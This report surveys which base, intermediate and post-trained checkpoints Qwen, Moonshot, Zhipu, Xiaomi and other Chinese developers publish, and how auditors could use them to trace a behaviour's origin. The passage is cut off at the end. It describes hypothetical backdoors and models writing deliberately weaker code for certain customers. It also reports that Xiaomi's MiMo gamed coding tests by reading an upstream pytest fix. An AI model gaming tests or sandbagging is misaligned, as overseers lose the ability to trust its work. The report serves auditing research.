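Qwen had a practical reason to use distillation. It tried both RL and on-policy distillation on mathematics and code, starting from the same 8B checkpoint, which had already been through off-policy distillation. RL raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. Qwen published neither the starting checkpoint nor the RL version. An auditor could have compared either one with the released 8B model to get some idea of what on-policy distillation changed.

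### Tracing a behaviour in Qwen3-8B

Qwen has published the base model for Qwen3-8B. Its page shows 533,651 downloads in a month, and researchers often use the small Qwen bases for RL experiments. Suppose that Qwen3-8B writes weaker code for certain customers, and an auditor tests the base with the same prompts and finds no such pattern. By the rule for two checkpoints, the behaviour arose in post-training.

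That is correct, but it explains little about the cause. Post-training for this model consisted of imitating a larger one, so the next step is to test the teachers. Yang and colleagues name two, both public chat models, but don't say which one taught which student, so the auditor has to try both.

If neither teacher shows the pattern, it most likely comes from the choice of training prompts or a side effect of distilling a large model into a small one. If the 32B model does show it, the 8B model may well have inherited it, and the 32B model could have acquired it in pretraining or in any of the four later stages. To separate pretraining from the later stages, the auditor needs Qwen3-32B-Base, which Qwen has withheld. The 8B model could therefore have acquired the behaviour in post-training from a teacher that acquired it in pretraining, and the auditor could not confirm or rule this out from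 the public checkpoints.

All the Qwen3 models learned from the same pretraining data, so the auditor can partly work around this by looking for the pattern in the six public bases, especially 14B-Base, the largest dense one. Finding it there would suggest that it came from the shared data, but its absence would be only weak evidence against pretraining, since a larger model can pick up rarer associations from the same text.

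A clean 8B model is also weak evidence that its teachers are clean, because distillation compares student and teacher only on the prompts that Qwen sampled. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in those prompts, the student had no direct example to learn from. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* adds that a student can absorb only part of a much stronger teacher's knowledge.

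Even with Qwen3-32B-Base, the auditor might have to examine older models. QwQ-32B generated the worked solutions for the teachers' cold start. Several Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of the pretraining text, including instructions and question-and-answer pairs, so a habit from those models could be in every Qwen3 base. These older models are easier to investigate because Qwen published the base of each open Qwen2.5 size, including the 32B base it used to make QwQ-32B.

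## Which checkpoints have Moonshot and Zhipu published?

In mid-2025, Moonshot published a base model with its flagship, Kimi K2, and Zhipu published one with GLM-4.5. Neither company appears to have published a base model for later updates to these models or for its 2026 flagship, Kimi K3 or GLM-5. The last public K2 base also lacks about half of the pretraining that the later K2 models received.

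The first table covers Moonshot's general language models. The entries from K2 to K2.6 are based on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page as of 26 May 2026. For the three newest models, "none found" means only that a search of their model cards, announcements and press coverage found no base checkpoint.

| Model | Weights published | Base published? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight (16B-A3B) | Feb 2025 | Yes |
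| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Yes, K2-Base |
| K2-Instruct-0905 | Sep 2025 | No new base |
| Kimi Linear (48B-A3B) | Oct 2025 | Yes |
| K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | No new base |
| K2.5 | Jan 2026 | No |
| K2.6 | By May 2026 | No |
| K2.7 Code | After 26 May 2026 | None found |
| K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | None found |
| K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 | None found |

### Moonshot's two small research models

Moonshot made Moonlight to show that Muon, a newer method of calculating weight updates, works for large language models. Moonshot said in the paper that it was releasing pretrained, instruction-tuned and intermediate checkpoints. The first two are on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the intermediate checkpoints were ever released, and an auditor should not rely on them until a working download is found.

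Moonshot also published a base and a chat model for Kimi Linear, which it used to try out Kimi Delta Attention, a more efficient form of attention that it later built into K3. Only the design carried over to K3, which is almost 60 times as large, so Kimi Linear's base model can't substitute for K3's.

### K2 and its direct descendants

Moonshot announced both the base and post-trained checkpoints of K2 in its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2-Base is over four times the size of the larger Qwen3 base that Alibaba withheld, so size alone does not prevent a developer from publishing a base model. Moonshot recommended K2-Base to researchers and builders who wanted full control over fine-tuning. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed about 9,900 recent downloads of K2-Base, compared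 with 1.38 million of the post-trained K2-Instruct-0905.

Moonshot AI's collection page *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists K2-Base with three finished models: K2-Instruct, K2-Instruct-0905 and K2-Thinking. The two-checkpoint rule works well for K2-Instruct. The other two probably descend from K2-Base as well, but K2-Instruct-0905 handles texts twice as long as K2-Instruct can, so Moonshot may have pretrained it further before post-training. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about attributing differences between K2-Base and K2-Instruct-0905 to post-training.

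### K2.5 and the missing 15 trillion tokens

K2.5 accepts images and video as well as text. Moonshot made it by continuing K2's pretraining. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes three stages of pretraining.

1. **Vision encoder.** Moonshot trained the part that turns images into a form the language model can use. It spent about 1 trillion tokens fitting this encoder to Moonlight, which was much cheaper than using K2, and then briefly adjusted the connection to the large model.
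2. **Joint pretraining.** It trained the encoder and the language model together on 15 trillion tokens of text and images. It also raised the share of code in the text.
3. **Mid-training.** It used higher-quality data, including worked reasoning, and lengthened the context from about 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. This took roughly another 700 billion tokens.

For K2.5, Moonshot released only what it calls the post-trained checkpoint, and its *Kimi K2.5* collection page still contained nothing else on 30 April 2026. Moonshot could have published the checkpoint from the end of stage 3 as a K2.5 base.

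K2-Base is therefore the nearest public base to K2.5, but the two are far apart. The language model was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens up to K2-Base and another 15.7 trillion before K2.5's post-training began. By contrast, the extra pretraining for DeepSeek's V3.1 was only about 5% of its total, and DeepSeek also published the resulting base.

Moonshot has also given two accounts of where K2.5 started. According to a surviving copy of the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the new pretraining was done "atop Kimi-K2-Base". According to the technical report, joint pretraining continued from "a near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint". The card may be a loose summary. If the report is more exact, K2.5 started from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of the run that produced K2-Base, not from K2-Base itself. Moonshot may have chosen the earlier checkpoint because K2's training ended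 with longer texts, while joint pretraining went back to short ones of about 4,000 tokens.

On the report's account the family looks like this:

- Late K2 pretraining checkpoint (withheld)
  - K2-Base (public)
    - K2-Instruct (public)
    - K2-Instruct-0905 (public; parent probable)
    - K2 Thinking (public; parent probable)
  - K2.5's base, after 15.7 trillion more tokens (withheld)
    - K2.5 (public)
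      - K2.6 (public; parent probable)
        - K2.7 Code (public)

The difference between the two accounts matters for subtraction. Write *N* for the near-end checkpoint and *M* for K2.5's unpublished base. Then, for the weights of the language model,

*W*(K2.5) − *W*(K2-Base) = [*W*(K2.5) − *W*(*M*)] + [*W*(*M*) − *W*(*N*)] − [*W*(K2-Base) − *W*(*N*)].

The first bracket is K2.5's post-training, and the second is its 15.7 trillion tokens of extra pretraining. The third is the last stretch of K2's pretraining, which has a minus sign because K2.5 never went through it. If the model card is right, *N* is K2-Base and the third bracket is zero. Otherwise, it is probably small. The second bracket is the main obstacle because an auditor studying post-training cannot remove it.

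### What K2-Base can still tell an auditor about K2.5

Testing K2-Base can help trace the source of a behavior in K2.5, such as writing weaker code for certain customers. If K2-Base does the same, the behavior most likely came from K2's pretraining. If it does not, the behavior arose either in the 15.7 trillion tokens of later training or in post-training, and no public checkpoint separates the two. If K2-Instruct were the model writing weaker code, the same negative result from K2-Base would rule out pretraining. The source is especially hard to trace for code because Moonshot increased code's share of the data between K2-Base and K2.5.

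K2-Base accepts only text, so an auditor can't test it for behaviour that depends on something in an image, such as a logo or a flag. Removing the multimodal model's vision encoder doesn't make its remaining weights comparable to K2-Base's, because joint pretraining also changed the language model's weights.

K2.5 could also have picked up a behaviour from the other branch of the tree through its SFT examples, which Moonshot wrote with the help of K2, K2 Thinking and a set of in-house expert models. An auditor can test K2 and K2 Thinking for the same behaviour, as with the teachers of Qwen's small models, but Moonshot hasn't published the in-house experts.

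The K2.5 report contains evidence of other checkpoints that would have helped outside researchers. Moonshot compared the model before and after a round of RL on visual tasks and found that scores on text-only tests also rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With both versions, an outsider could study what else that round changed. Moonshot also trained K2.5 to divide a task among several copies of a model, using frozen checkpoints from earlier in training as the copies. In a separate experiment, it trained K2 Thinking to reason more briefly, which cut its output by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy. Comparing the model before and after that training would be unusually clean, since a single round of RL separates the two versions, but the K2 collection contains only one version of K2 Thinking.

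### K2.6 and K2.7 Code

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes K2.6 only as "an update to the Kimi series". A copy of Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion parameters, 61 layers and 384 experts, which match the K2 family. Moonshot also puts K2.6 in the same collection as K2.5. K2.6 was therefore probably built from K2.5 or K2.5's unpublished base, but this evidence does not show whether Moonshot did more pretraining in between.

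K2.7 Code has a clearer parent, if a third-party index is right. The labindex entry *kimi k2.7 code* lists "kimi-k2.6" under "Base model". That heading can mislead anyone looking for bases, because on model-sharing sites it often means whatever model the developer started from, which can be a finished chat model, as it is here. An auditor could compare K2.7 Code with K2.6 to study the last step, but successive chat models only partly substitute for a base.

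*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, continued pretraining Moonshot's K2.5 on code to build its own model.

### K3 starts a new tree

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. K2 has a different architecture, so its weights don't correspond to K3's, and the K2-Base weights can't be meaningfully subtracted from them.

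Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot wrote that it was releasing "the full Kimi K3 model weights". "Full" probably means every parameter of the finished model, rather than the finished model and its base, and the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists no base version. Two days after the release, in a set of independent study notes also titled *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis summed up what Moonshot had made public as the weights and six code repositories, without mentioning a base.

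According to the same notes, K3's post-training resembles that of DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot first applied SFT, then used RL to train nine experts, one for each combination of a domain and a level of reasoning effort, and finally merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. The number matches Moonshot's own description of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three effort settings (low, high and max). Training therefore produced at least 11 checkpoints before the finished K3 that an auditor might want: the base, the model after SFT and the nine experts. If K3 wrote flawed code only at low effort, for instance, the auditor would test the low-effort coding expert first.

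Even if K3's base model were available, subtracting its weights from the released model's would give a slightly messy result, as it does for DeepSeek's V4. From SFT onwards, Moonshot trained K3 to work with its weights rounded to four bits each, so the difference would include the effect of rounding. Comparing the two models' outputs would avoid that problem.

### K3.1 Pro and its unpublished twin

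Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" made with much more computing power for post-training.

That phrase could mean two things. Moonshot may have continued training the finished K3, in which case the two public models differ only by the new training. Or it may have gone back to K3's base and done a larger post-training run, in which case the two models were trained separately from the same base, as the two V4-Flash versions were if DeepSeek restarted from the base. Either way, K3.1 Pro seems to have the same base as K3, so uploading that base once would serve auditors of both models.

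Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to make the open release less useful to hackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also trained a version with that material left in. Auditors would want this checkpoint too. The results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws were as follows:

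| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3 | Yes |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 | No |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | Yes |

The cuts reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 from 57.2 to 47.7 percentage points. Outsiders could learn a good deal from comparing the two versions, such as whether the released model lacks the knowledge or merely uses it less readily. But publishing the stronger version would undo the precaution, so Moonshot has a clear reason to withhold it, which is not true of any other checkpoint that either company has withheld. K3's base, for example, precedes all of this training.

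### Zhipu from GLM-4 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai, has a shorter record of releasing its flagship models openly. In 2024 it offered its largest GLM-4 models only as a paid service. The table lists its main open text models. The entries for GLM-4.6, 4.7 and 5 cover what Zhipu released at launch, and a later upload could change them.

| Model | Date | Base published? |
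|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | Jun 2024 | Yes |
| GLM-4-0414 (9B, 32B) | Apr 2025 | 32B only |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.5-Air | Jul 2025 | Yes, both |
| GLM-4.6 | Sep 2025 | None at launch |
| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | None at launch |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | None at launch |
| GLM-5.1 | By May 2026 | None found |
| GLM-5.2 | By Jul 2026 | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | By Oct 2026 | Unclear |

Zhipu's April 2025 series is the most useful to an auditor, although later models are more powerful. It includes a 32B base model, the chat model GLM-4-32B-0414 and the reasoning model GLM-Z1-32B-0414. Zhipu trained the chat model from the base, then trained the reasoning model from the chat model, with a cold start on worked examples followed by RL. The chat model is therefore also an intermediate checkpoint of the reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is not an intermediate checkpoint of R1, because DeepSeek did not train R1 from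 R1-Zero's weights.

With GLM-4.5, Zhipu released its flagship openly and continued to publish base checkpoints. It pretrained the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air separately, so each has its own base. Pretraining used about 23 trillion tokens. Zhipu then trained three experts, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat, and distilled them into a single model. It did not publish the experts, so the public checkpoints only allow comparison of each model before and after post-training.

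GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 are about the same size as GLM-4.5, and their weights have the same layout as those of GLM-4.5-Base, so an auditor can subtract the base weights from theirs. The difference is harder to interpret because Zhipu did not publish a full technical report for either update that establishes which checkpoint its training started from. GLM-4.6 handles up to 200,000 tokens of text, up from 128,000 in GLM-4.5, which suggests at least some extra training on long documents. GLM-4.5-Base is probably an ancestor of both models, but a behaviour that appears in GLM-4.7 and not in that base could come from later pretraining as easily as from post-training.

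Zhipu pretrained GLM-5 from scratch on 28.5 trillion tokens. The model has a different attention mechanism from GLM-4.5 and roughly twice as many parameters, at 744 billion. These differences make GLM-4.5-Base unsuitable as a baseline for GLM-5, and Zhipu did not release a GLM-5 base model.

Brand and Lambert call GLM-5.1 an update to GLM-5 that concentrates on long tasks, which suggests a shared base but doesn't prove it. There is less evidence about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot was comparing K3 with GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), a paper on training methods, cites Hugging Face cards for both GLM models. Both therefore have public pages, but citing a chat model's card is not evidence about a base. The paper also cites GLM-5.3's configuration file, which gives the model's dimensions. Anyone can compare these with GLM-5's.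 Different dimensions would suggest new pretraining, but identical ones would not show whether the two models share a base.

### A base for the first model and none for its updates?

In 2025 Moonshot published a base model with K2 but not with K2-Instruct-0905 or K2 Thinking, and Zhipu published one with GLM-4.5 but not with GLM-4.6 or GLM-4.7. DeepSeek likewise published no new base with V3-0324 or R1-0528. Leaving out a new base is reasonable if an update consists only of new post-training, since the base model hasn't changed.

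K2.5 was the first exception to the pattern of publishing base checkpoints for new generations but not for updates. It had as much new pretraining as a new generation, but Moonshot numbered it as an update and, as with an update, published no base. GLM-5 and K3 followed, and both were clearly new generations but apparently had no published bases. Zhipu launched GLM-5 within weeks of K2.5, so the two companies changed course at about the same time, though neither has given a reason.

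The lack of public base checkpoints for GLM-5 and K3 is a greater loss than it would have been for another update to an earlier model. GLM-4.7 and K2 Thinking probably descend from public bases, even if some of the steps in between are missing. GLM-5, K3 and the models made from them have no known public checkpoint from before post-training, so an auditor can compare only finished models.

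## Which other Chinese developers publish more training stages, and which publish fewer?

Some Chinese developers have published stages that DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and Zhipu usually withhold. Xiaomi released a small model at every main stage of its training. Xiaohongshu and Ant Group released checkpoints from partway through pretraining, StepFun released one from mid-training, and ByteDance released two versions of a base model trained on different data. Most of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Xiaomi released a much less complete set of stages for its trillion-parameter model than for its 7-billion-parameter one.

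### Xiaomi's MiMo-7B has the full set

Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, released the reasoning model MiMo-7B in April 2025. The company's *MiMo* collection on Hugging Face holds five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | What it is | Recent downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | Random | Base model | 156,000 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base | RL-only checkpoint | 1,080 |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | Base | Intermediate checkpoint | 1,300 |
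| MiMo-7B-RL | SFT | Finished model | 99,100 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | Unclear | Update of May 2025 | 6,170 |

An auditor can split the total change in MiMo-7B's weights into the part due to SFT and the part due to RL. This isn't possible with R1's public checkpoints because DeepSeek did not release Dev3, the checkpoint between those two stages. The MiMo-7B release also includes RL-Zero, a second branch from the same base.

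Like the final V4-Flash, MiMo-7B has an extra part that drafts tokens ahead, in this case a single layer. According to Xiaomi's model card, *MiMo 7B RL Zero*, this layer was trained during pretraining and SFT, then frozen during RL. It should therefore be identical in the SFT and RL checkpoints, which helps with the subtraction because everything that RL changed should be in the rest of the network.

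Xiaomi enlarged the SFT set from about 500,000 examples to 6 million before making the May update, MiMo-7B-RL-0530, so the published SFT checkpoint may not be the update's parent. An auditor can pair MiMo-7B-SFT with MiMo-7B-RL more confidently than with RL-0530.

### From MiMo-V2 to V2.5

Xiaomi's next language models were much larger, and not all of them were open. In December 2025 it released base and chat versions of V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. According to the encyclopedia article *Xiaomi MiMo*, V2-Pro and V2-Omni were proprietary, and customers could use V2-Pro only through a paid service.

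V2.5-Pro followed in April 2026, with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of which are used for each token. Xiaomi called it "fully open-sourced" and listed the weights, tokenizer and model card as the available downloads. In Lambert's terms, that makes it open-weight, not open-source. Xiaomi probably published the V2.5 bases too, but an auditor should confirm that the files are there before relying on them.

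### What is MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL?

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 on 21 September 2026 under the MIT licence (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). On that day, Xiaomi's collection page, *MiMo-V2.6*, listed three models: MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL and the small MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. It listed no base or SFT checkpoint, and no model named simply "MiMo-V2.6-Pro".

The technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a short SFT stage before the RL, so, unlike "RL-Zero", "RL" in these names does not mean RL-only. The full sequence is as follows.

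1. **Pretraining.** Xiaomi trained the language network on text alone, then joined it to image and audio encoders and trained everything together. Pro saw 27 trillion tokens in the text stage and 3 trillion in the mixed stage. Flash saw 26 trillion and 22 trillion.
2. **Mid-training.** Xiaomi switched to data centred on agents, such as records of models carrying out coding and research tasks, and extended the context to a million tokens. It also changed the optimiser (the method of calculating weight updates) and began training the model to work with four-bit weights.
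3. **SFT.** The report calls this stage short and does not dwell on it.
4. **RL.** Xiaomi trained on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together in a single run. The results are Pro-RL and Flash-RL.

According to Franzen, the RL run took 30 steps in under six days and cost about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts. At 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens a step, the run used 81 to 111 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the number used in Pro's pretraining. Over the run, Pro's score on the software engineering test DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

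The scores at the start of the run are in effect scores for the SFT checkpoints, which Xiaomi did not list for download. Xiaomi kept at least one SFT model, because it used MiMo-V2.6-SFT to grade office tasks during RL. The SFT stage could therefore influence Pro-RL through these rewards as well as through the weights it inherited from an SFT checkpoint. If the grader was biased towards a certain kind of answer, RL could have strengthened that bias, and an auditor cannot test for this without the grader.

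Part of the missing checkpoint may be recoverable. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. *MiMo-V2.6* describes freezing the router during RL to keep training stable, so the routers in Pro-RL should match those in its SFT parent, though the rest of that parent remains unknown.

### How does Pro-RL differ from the final V2.6-Pro?

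Brand and Lambert call V2.6-Pro "the final model from this recipe" and treat Pro-RL as a separate release. The most likely difference is that V2.6-Pro went through one more round of distillation. After the RL results, the technical report describes broadening the model's abilities with a method called MOPD2. The name suggests multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi had used for V2-Flash and which resembles DeepSeek's method for V4. If so, Pro-RL is an intermediate checkpoint of V2.6-Pro from just before the last stage, which developers almost never publish for a model of this size.

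It is unclear whether the final model is also public. Franzen wrote that anyone could download V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi's collection, but the files there on the day of release were the RL ones, and the article's link to the technical report leads to the Pro-RL page. Franzen may have treated the two as the same model, or Xiaomi may have uploaded the final version later. Findings from an audit of the downloaded Pro-RL may not hold for the V2.6-Pro that Xiaomi sells as a service.

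The other end of the comparison is also uncertain. Brand and Lambert say that Pro-RL reuses the V2.5 bases. If so, its starting point is probably public. But mid-training, SFT and RL separate that base from Pro-RL, and the 3 trillion tokens of mixed pretraining may too, if the V2.5-Pro base was made before Xiaomi added images and sound.

In early experiments, Xiaomi's MiMo looked for ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. Asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and read the fix there. In response, Xiaomi wrote examples in which the model catches and corrects its own faulty reasoning, and added them to mid-training. During RL, it also gave zero reward to any attempt that its grader confirmed as cheating. If an auditor found that the V2.5 base takes such shortcuts and Pro-RL does not, comparing the two checkpoints would not show whether the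 mid-training examples, SFT or the zero-reward rule in RL was responsible. The comparison also would not show whether the model lost the inclination to cheat or only learned which forms of cheating the grader catches.

Hugging Face lists Pro-RL at 524 billion parameters and Flash-RL at 159 billion, about half their real sizes of 1.02 trillion and 310 billion. This is probably because the files pack two four-bit weights into each byte and the site counts the bytes. If so, subtraction has the same rounding problem here as with V4 and K3.

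Xiaomi released some of its RL environments (the tasks and the programs that score them), the software for running RL, and records of how the training went, all of which most developers keep private. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B is meant as a starting point for experiments with them. An outsider can run RL on the 9B model and save a checkpoint after every step, which gives a complete record of how training in those environments changes a small model. Because this approximates Pro's RL stage on different weights, the results can suggest where to look in Pro-RL but cannot prove what happened there.

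### Checkpoints from within pretraining

Three developers have published checkpoints from earlier in the process.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| dots.llm1 (Xiaohongshu) | 142B-A14B | Every 1 trillion; final base at 11.2 trillion |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (Ant Group) | 16B-A1.5B | 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion; final base later |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 196B-A11B | Base and mid-training checkpoint; separate counts unclear |

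Xiaohongshu, the social network also called Rednote, released dots.llm1 in June 2025 as a base and a chat model. It also released a checkpoint after every trillion training tokens, according to The Decoder's *rednote releases its first open source llm with a mixture of experts*. The run used 11.2 trillion tokens, so it should have produced 11 checkpoints before the final base. Each interval covers about 9% of the run, so an auditor can tell when a behaviour appeared in training much more precisely than with any large model from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot or Zhipu.

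Xiaohongshu also says it used no synthetic data in pretraining, meaning no text it had generated with other models for training. Qwen3's pretraining included trillions of such tokens from Qwen2.5 models. An auditor who finds an odd behavior in the dots.llm1 base model can therefore consider it less likely that the model learned it from another model's output, although web pages now contain plenty of chatbot text and some will have got into the training data.

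Ant Group, the payments company, released Ling-mini-2.0 with five pretraining checkpoints, according to the model card, *Ling mini 2.0*: the final base model and four from earlier in the run. They are five times as far apart as Xiaohongshu's, but the model is small enough for a university group to run, and Ant released the checkpoints with research by such groups in mind.

One of the four turns out to have a descendant of its own. Ant also makes reasoning models under the name Ring, and a copy of the model page, inclusionAI's *Ring mini 2.0*, gives the base model as Ling-mini-base-2.0-20T. (inclusionAI is the name under which Ant publishes its models.) If that entry is accurate, the family looks like this:

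- Ling-mini-base-2.0-20T (public)
  - Ling-mini-base-2.0, the final base (public)
    - Ling-mini-2.0 (public)
  - Ring-mini-2.0 (public)

Ring-mini-2.0 was trained from the 20-trillion-token checkpoint, not the final base that most people would pick for an audit. Comparing it with the final base would subtract the effect of any training between those two checkpoints, just as comparing K2.5 with K2 subtracts the last stretch of K2's pretraining. The right checkpoint is available only because Ant published more than one.

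Ant has published fewer training stages for its larger models. NVIDIA's software documentation page *Ling 2.0* lists a base model for the 100-billion-parameter Ling-flash-2.0 but no earlier checkpoints. InclusionAI's model card *Ling 1T*, for the trillion-parameter Ling-1T, describes a Ling-1T-base pretrained on more than 20 trillion tokens. That description doesn't establish whether the public can download the base model.

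StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, released Step-3.5-Flash in February 2026. It also published *Step-3.5-Flash-Base*, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and *Step-3.5-Flash-Base-Midtrain*. The names suggest that the first comes from before mid-training and the second from after it. If so, an auditor can test the model as it was before mid-training, which no base from Qwen or DeepSeek's recent models permits.

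StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives a training total of 17.2 trillion tokens. It isn't clear whether that includes mid-training, so neither the base checkpoint nor the mid-trained one has a firm token count. The report also gives the base model a score of 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That is higher than the score for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp base, which has about three times as many parameters. Since the Step base is public, outsiders can rerun the test.

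NVIDIA's *Step 3.7 Flash* describes StepFun's next model as built on Step 3.5 Flash and able to take images as input. "Built on" could refer to either base checkpoint or to the finished chat model. It is also unclear whether Moonshot's K2.6 was built on a base checkpoint or a finished chat model.

### ByteDance's two versions of one base

In August 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seed-OSS-36B with two base models that differ in their training data, whereas all the other checkpoints described so far differ in how far training had gone. ByteDance included synthetic instruction data (machine-written requests paired with answers) in the pretraining of Seed-OSS-36B-Base, but not in that of Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn (for "without synthetic").

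The model card *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* reports that synthetic data improved scores on most benchmarks, which is why ByteDance made the version with that data the standard one. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* says the company released the version without it to help researchers. Instruction data in pretraining may affect research on post-training, since it is hard to measure what SFT teaches a base model that has already been trained on instructions.

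The pair works as an experiment with one ingredient removed. Say that the Seed-OSS chat model refuses to discuss some political subject. An auditor can put the same prompts to both bases and read the result roughly like this:

| Base with synthetic data | Base without it | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | The synthetic instruction data |
| Refuses | Refuses | The rest of the pretraining text |
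| Answers | Answers | Post-training |
| Answers | Refuses | The other text, with the synthetic data weakening the habit |

The first row is the most valuable because it lets the auditor identify the kind of data the refusals came from. Another model wrote that data, so the auditor would next need to find out which one. With an ordinary base model, the auditor would learn only that the refusals predate post-training.

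ByteDance has not said whether it replaced the synthetic data with other text or trained on fewer tokens. Either choice would change more than one thing between the versions. ByteDance also ran each version only once, so a small difference in how often the base models refuse could be chance, though a large and consistent difference would be hard to explain that way.

The usefulness of subtracting one version's weights from the other's also depends on whether ByteDance trained both from random weights or split them from a shared checkpoint partway through. Two networks trained separately can learn the same things but store them in different places, which would make subtraction close to useless. Comparing outputs works in either case. The chat model was probably trained from the standard base, so the version without synthetic data is related to the chat model but isn't an earlier stage of it.

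### Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Meituan

Tencent and Baidu have followed the simple pattern of releasing a base model and a chat model. In June 2025 Tencent released Hunyuan-A13B, with 80 billion parameters, and labelled its base "Pretrain", so a search for "Base" would miss it. It had used the same label for the much larger Hunyuan-Large the year before. Baidu released its ERNIE 4.5 family the same month, including a base for the largest text model, which has 300 billion parameters. The "PT" at the end of many ERNIE file names stands for the software library PyTorch, not for pretraining or post-training.

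Moonshot and Zhipu released K2-Base and GLM-4.5-Base in mid-2025, shortly after Qwen declined to release the base model of its 235-billion-parameter flagship. Baidu had released its 300-billion-parameter base model a few weeks before those two.

MiniMax and Meituan have published fewer training stages. MiniMax released only the finished M2 model in October 2025. In March 2026, Brand and Lambert singled out its successor, M2.5, as a rival to the larger GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but did not mention a base model for it. Meituan, a food-delivery company, launched the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash in September 2025 as a downloadable chat model. The technical report includes benchmark scores for a base model, but Meituan did not release it at launch.

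For the newest models from three of these companies, Tencent's Hy4, MiniMax's M3 and Meituan's LongCat-2.5, it is unclear whether a public base exists.

### Developers by release pattern

The middle column shows the fullest set of checkpoints each developer has published for any one model. The right-hand column shows what the developer has published for a larger or newer open model, if there is one. "Chat only" means that no public base model is known.

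| Developer | Fullest release | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B: base, SFT, RL-only, finished model | V2.6-Pro: RL checkpoint; base probably, from V2.5 |
| Xiaohongshu | dots.llm1: pretraining series, base, chat | None covered |
| Ant Group | Ling-mini-2.0: pretraining series, base, chat | Ling-1T: chat; base unclear |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM: pretraining series, base, chat | V4-Pro: base and chat; V4.1-Flash: chat only |
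| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash: base, mid-training checkpoint, chat | Step 3.7 Flash: unclear |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS: two alternative bases, chat | None covered |
| Zhipu | GLM-Z1-32B: base, chat, reasoning model | GLM-5: chat only |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B: base and chat | Hy4: unclear |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5: base and chat | None covered |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: base and chat | K3: chat only |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Small Qwen3 models: base and chat | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B: chat only |
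| MiniMax | M2: chat only | M3: unclear |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash: chat only | LongCat-2.5: unclear |

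## Have Chinese developers become more or less willing to publish these checkpoints?

Chinese developers have become less willing to publish base checkpoints for their largest models. In the count below, they published one for every flagship in 2023 and 2024, for six or seven of twelve in 2025, and for between two and seven of twelve in 2026. Intermediate checkpoints have always been rare, and those that still appear come mostly from different companies than before.

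### Early releases with intermediate checkpoints

Several of the most complete releases date from 2023 and early 2024, when most open Chinese models were small. One was DeepSeek LLM, which included its pretraining checkpoints. Four others came from developers that earlier sections did not cover.

| Model | Date | Largest size | Intermediate checkpoints published |
|---|---|---|---|
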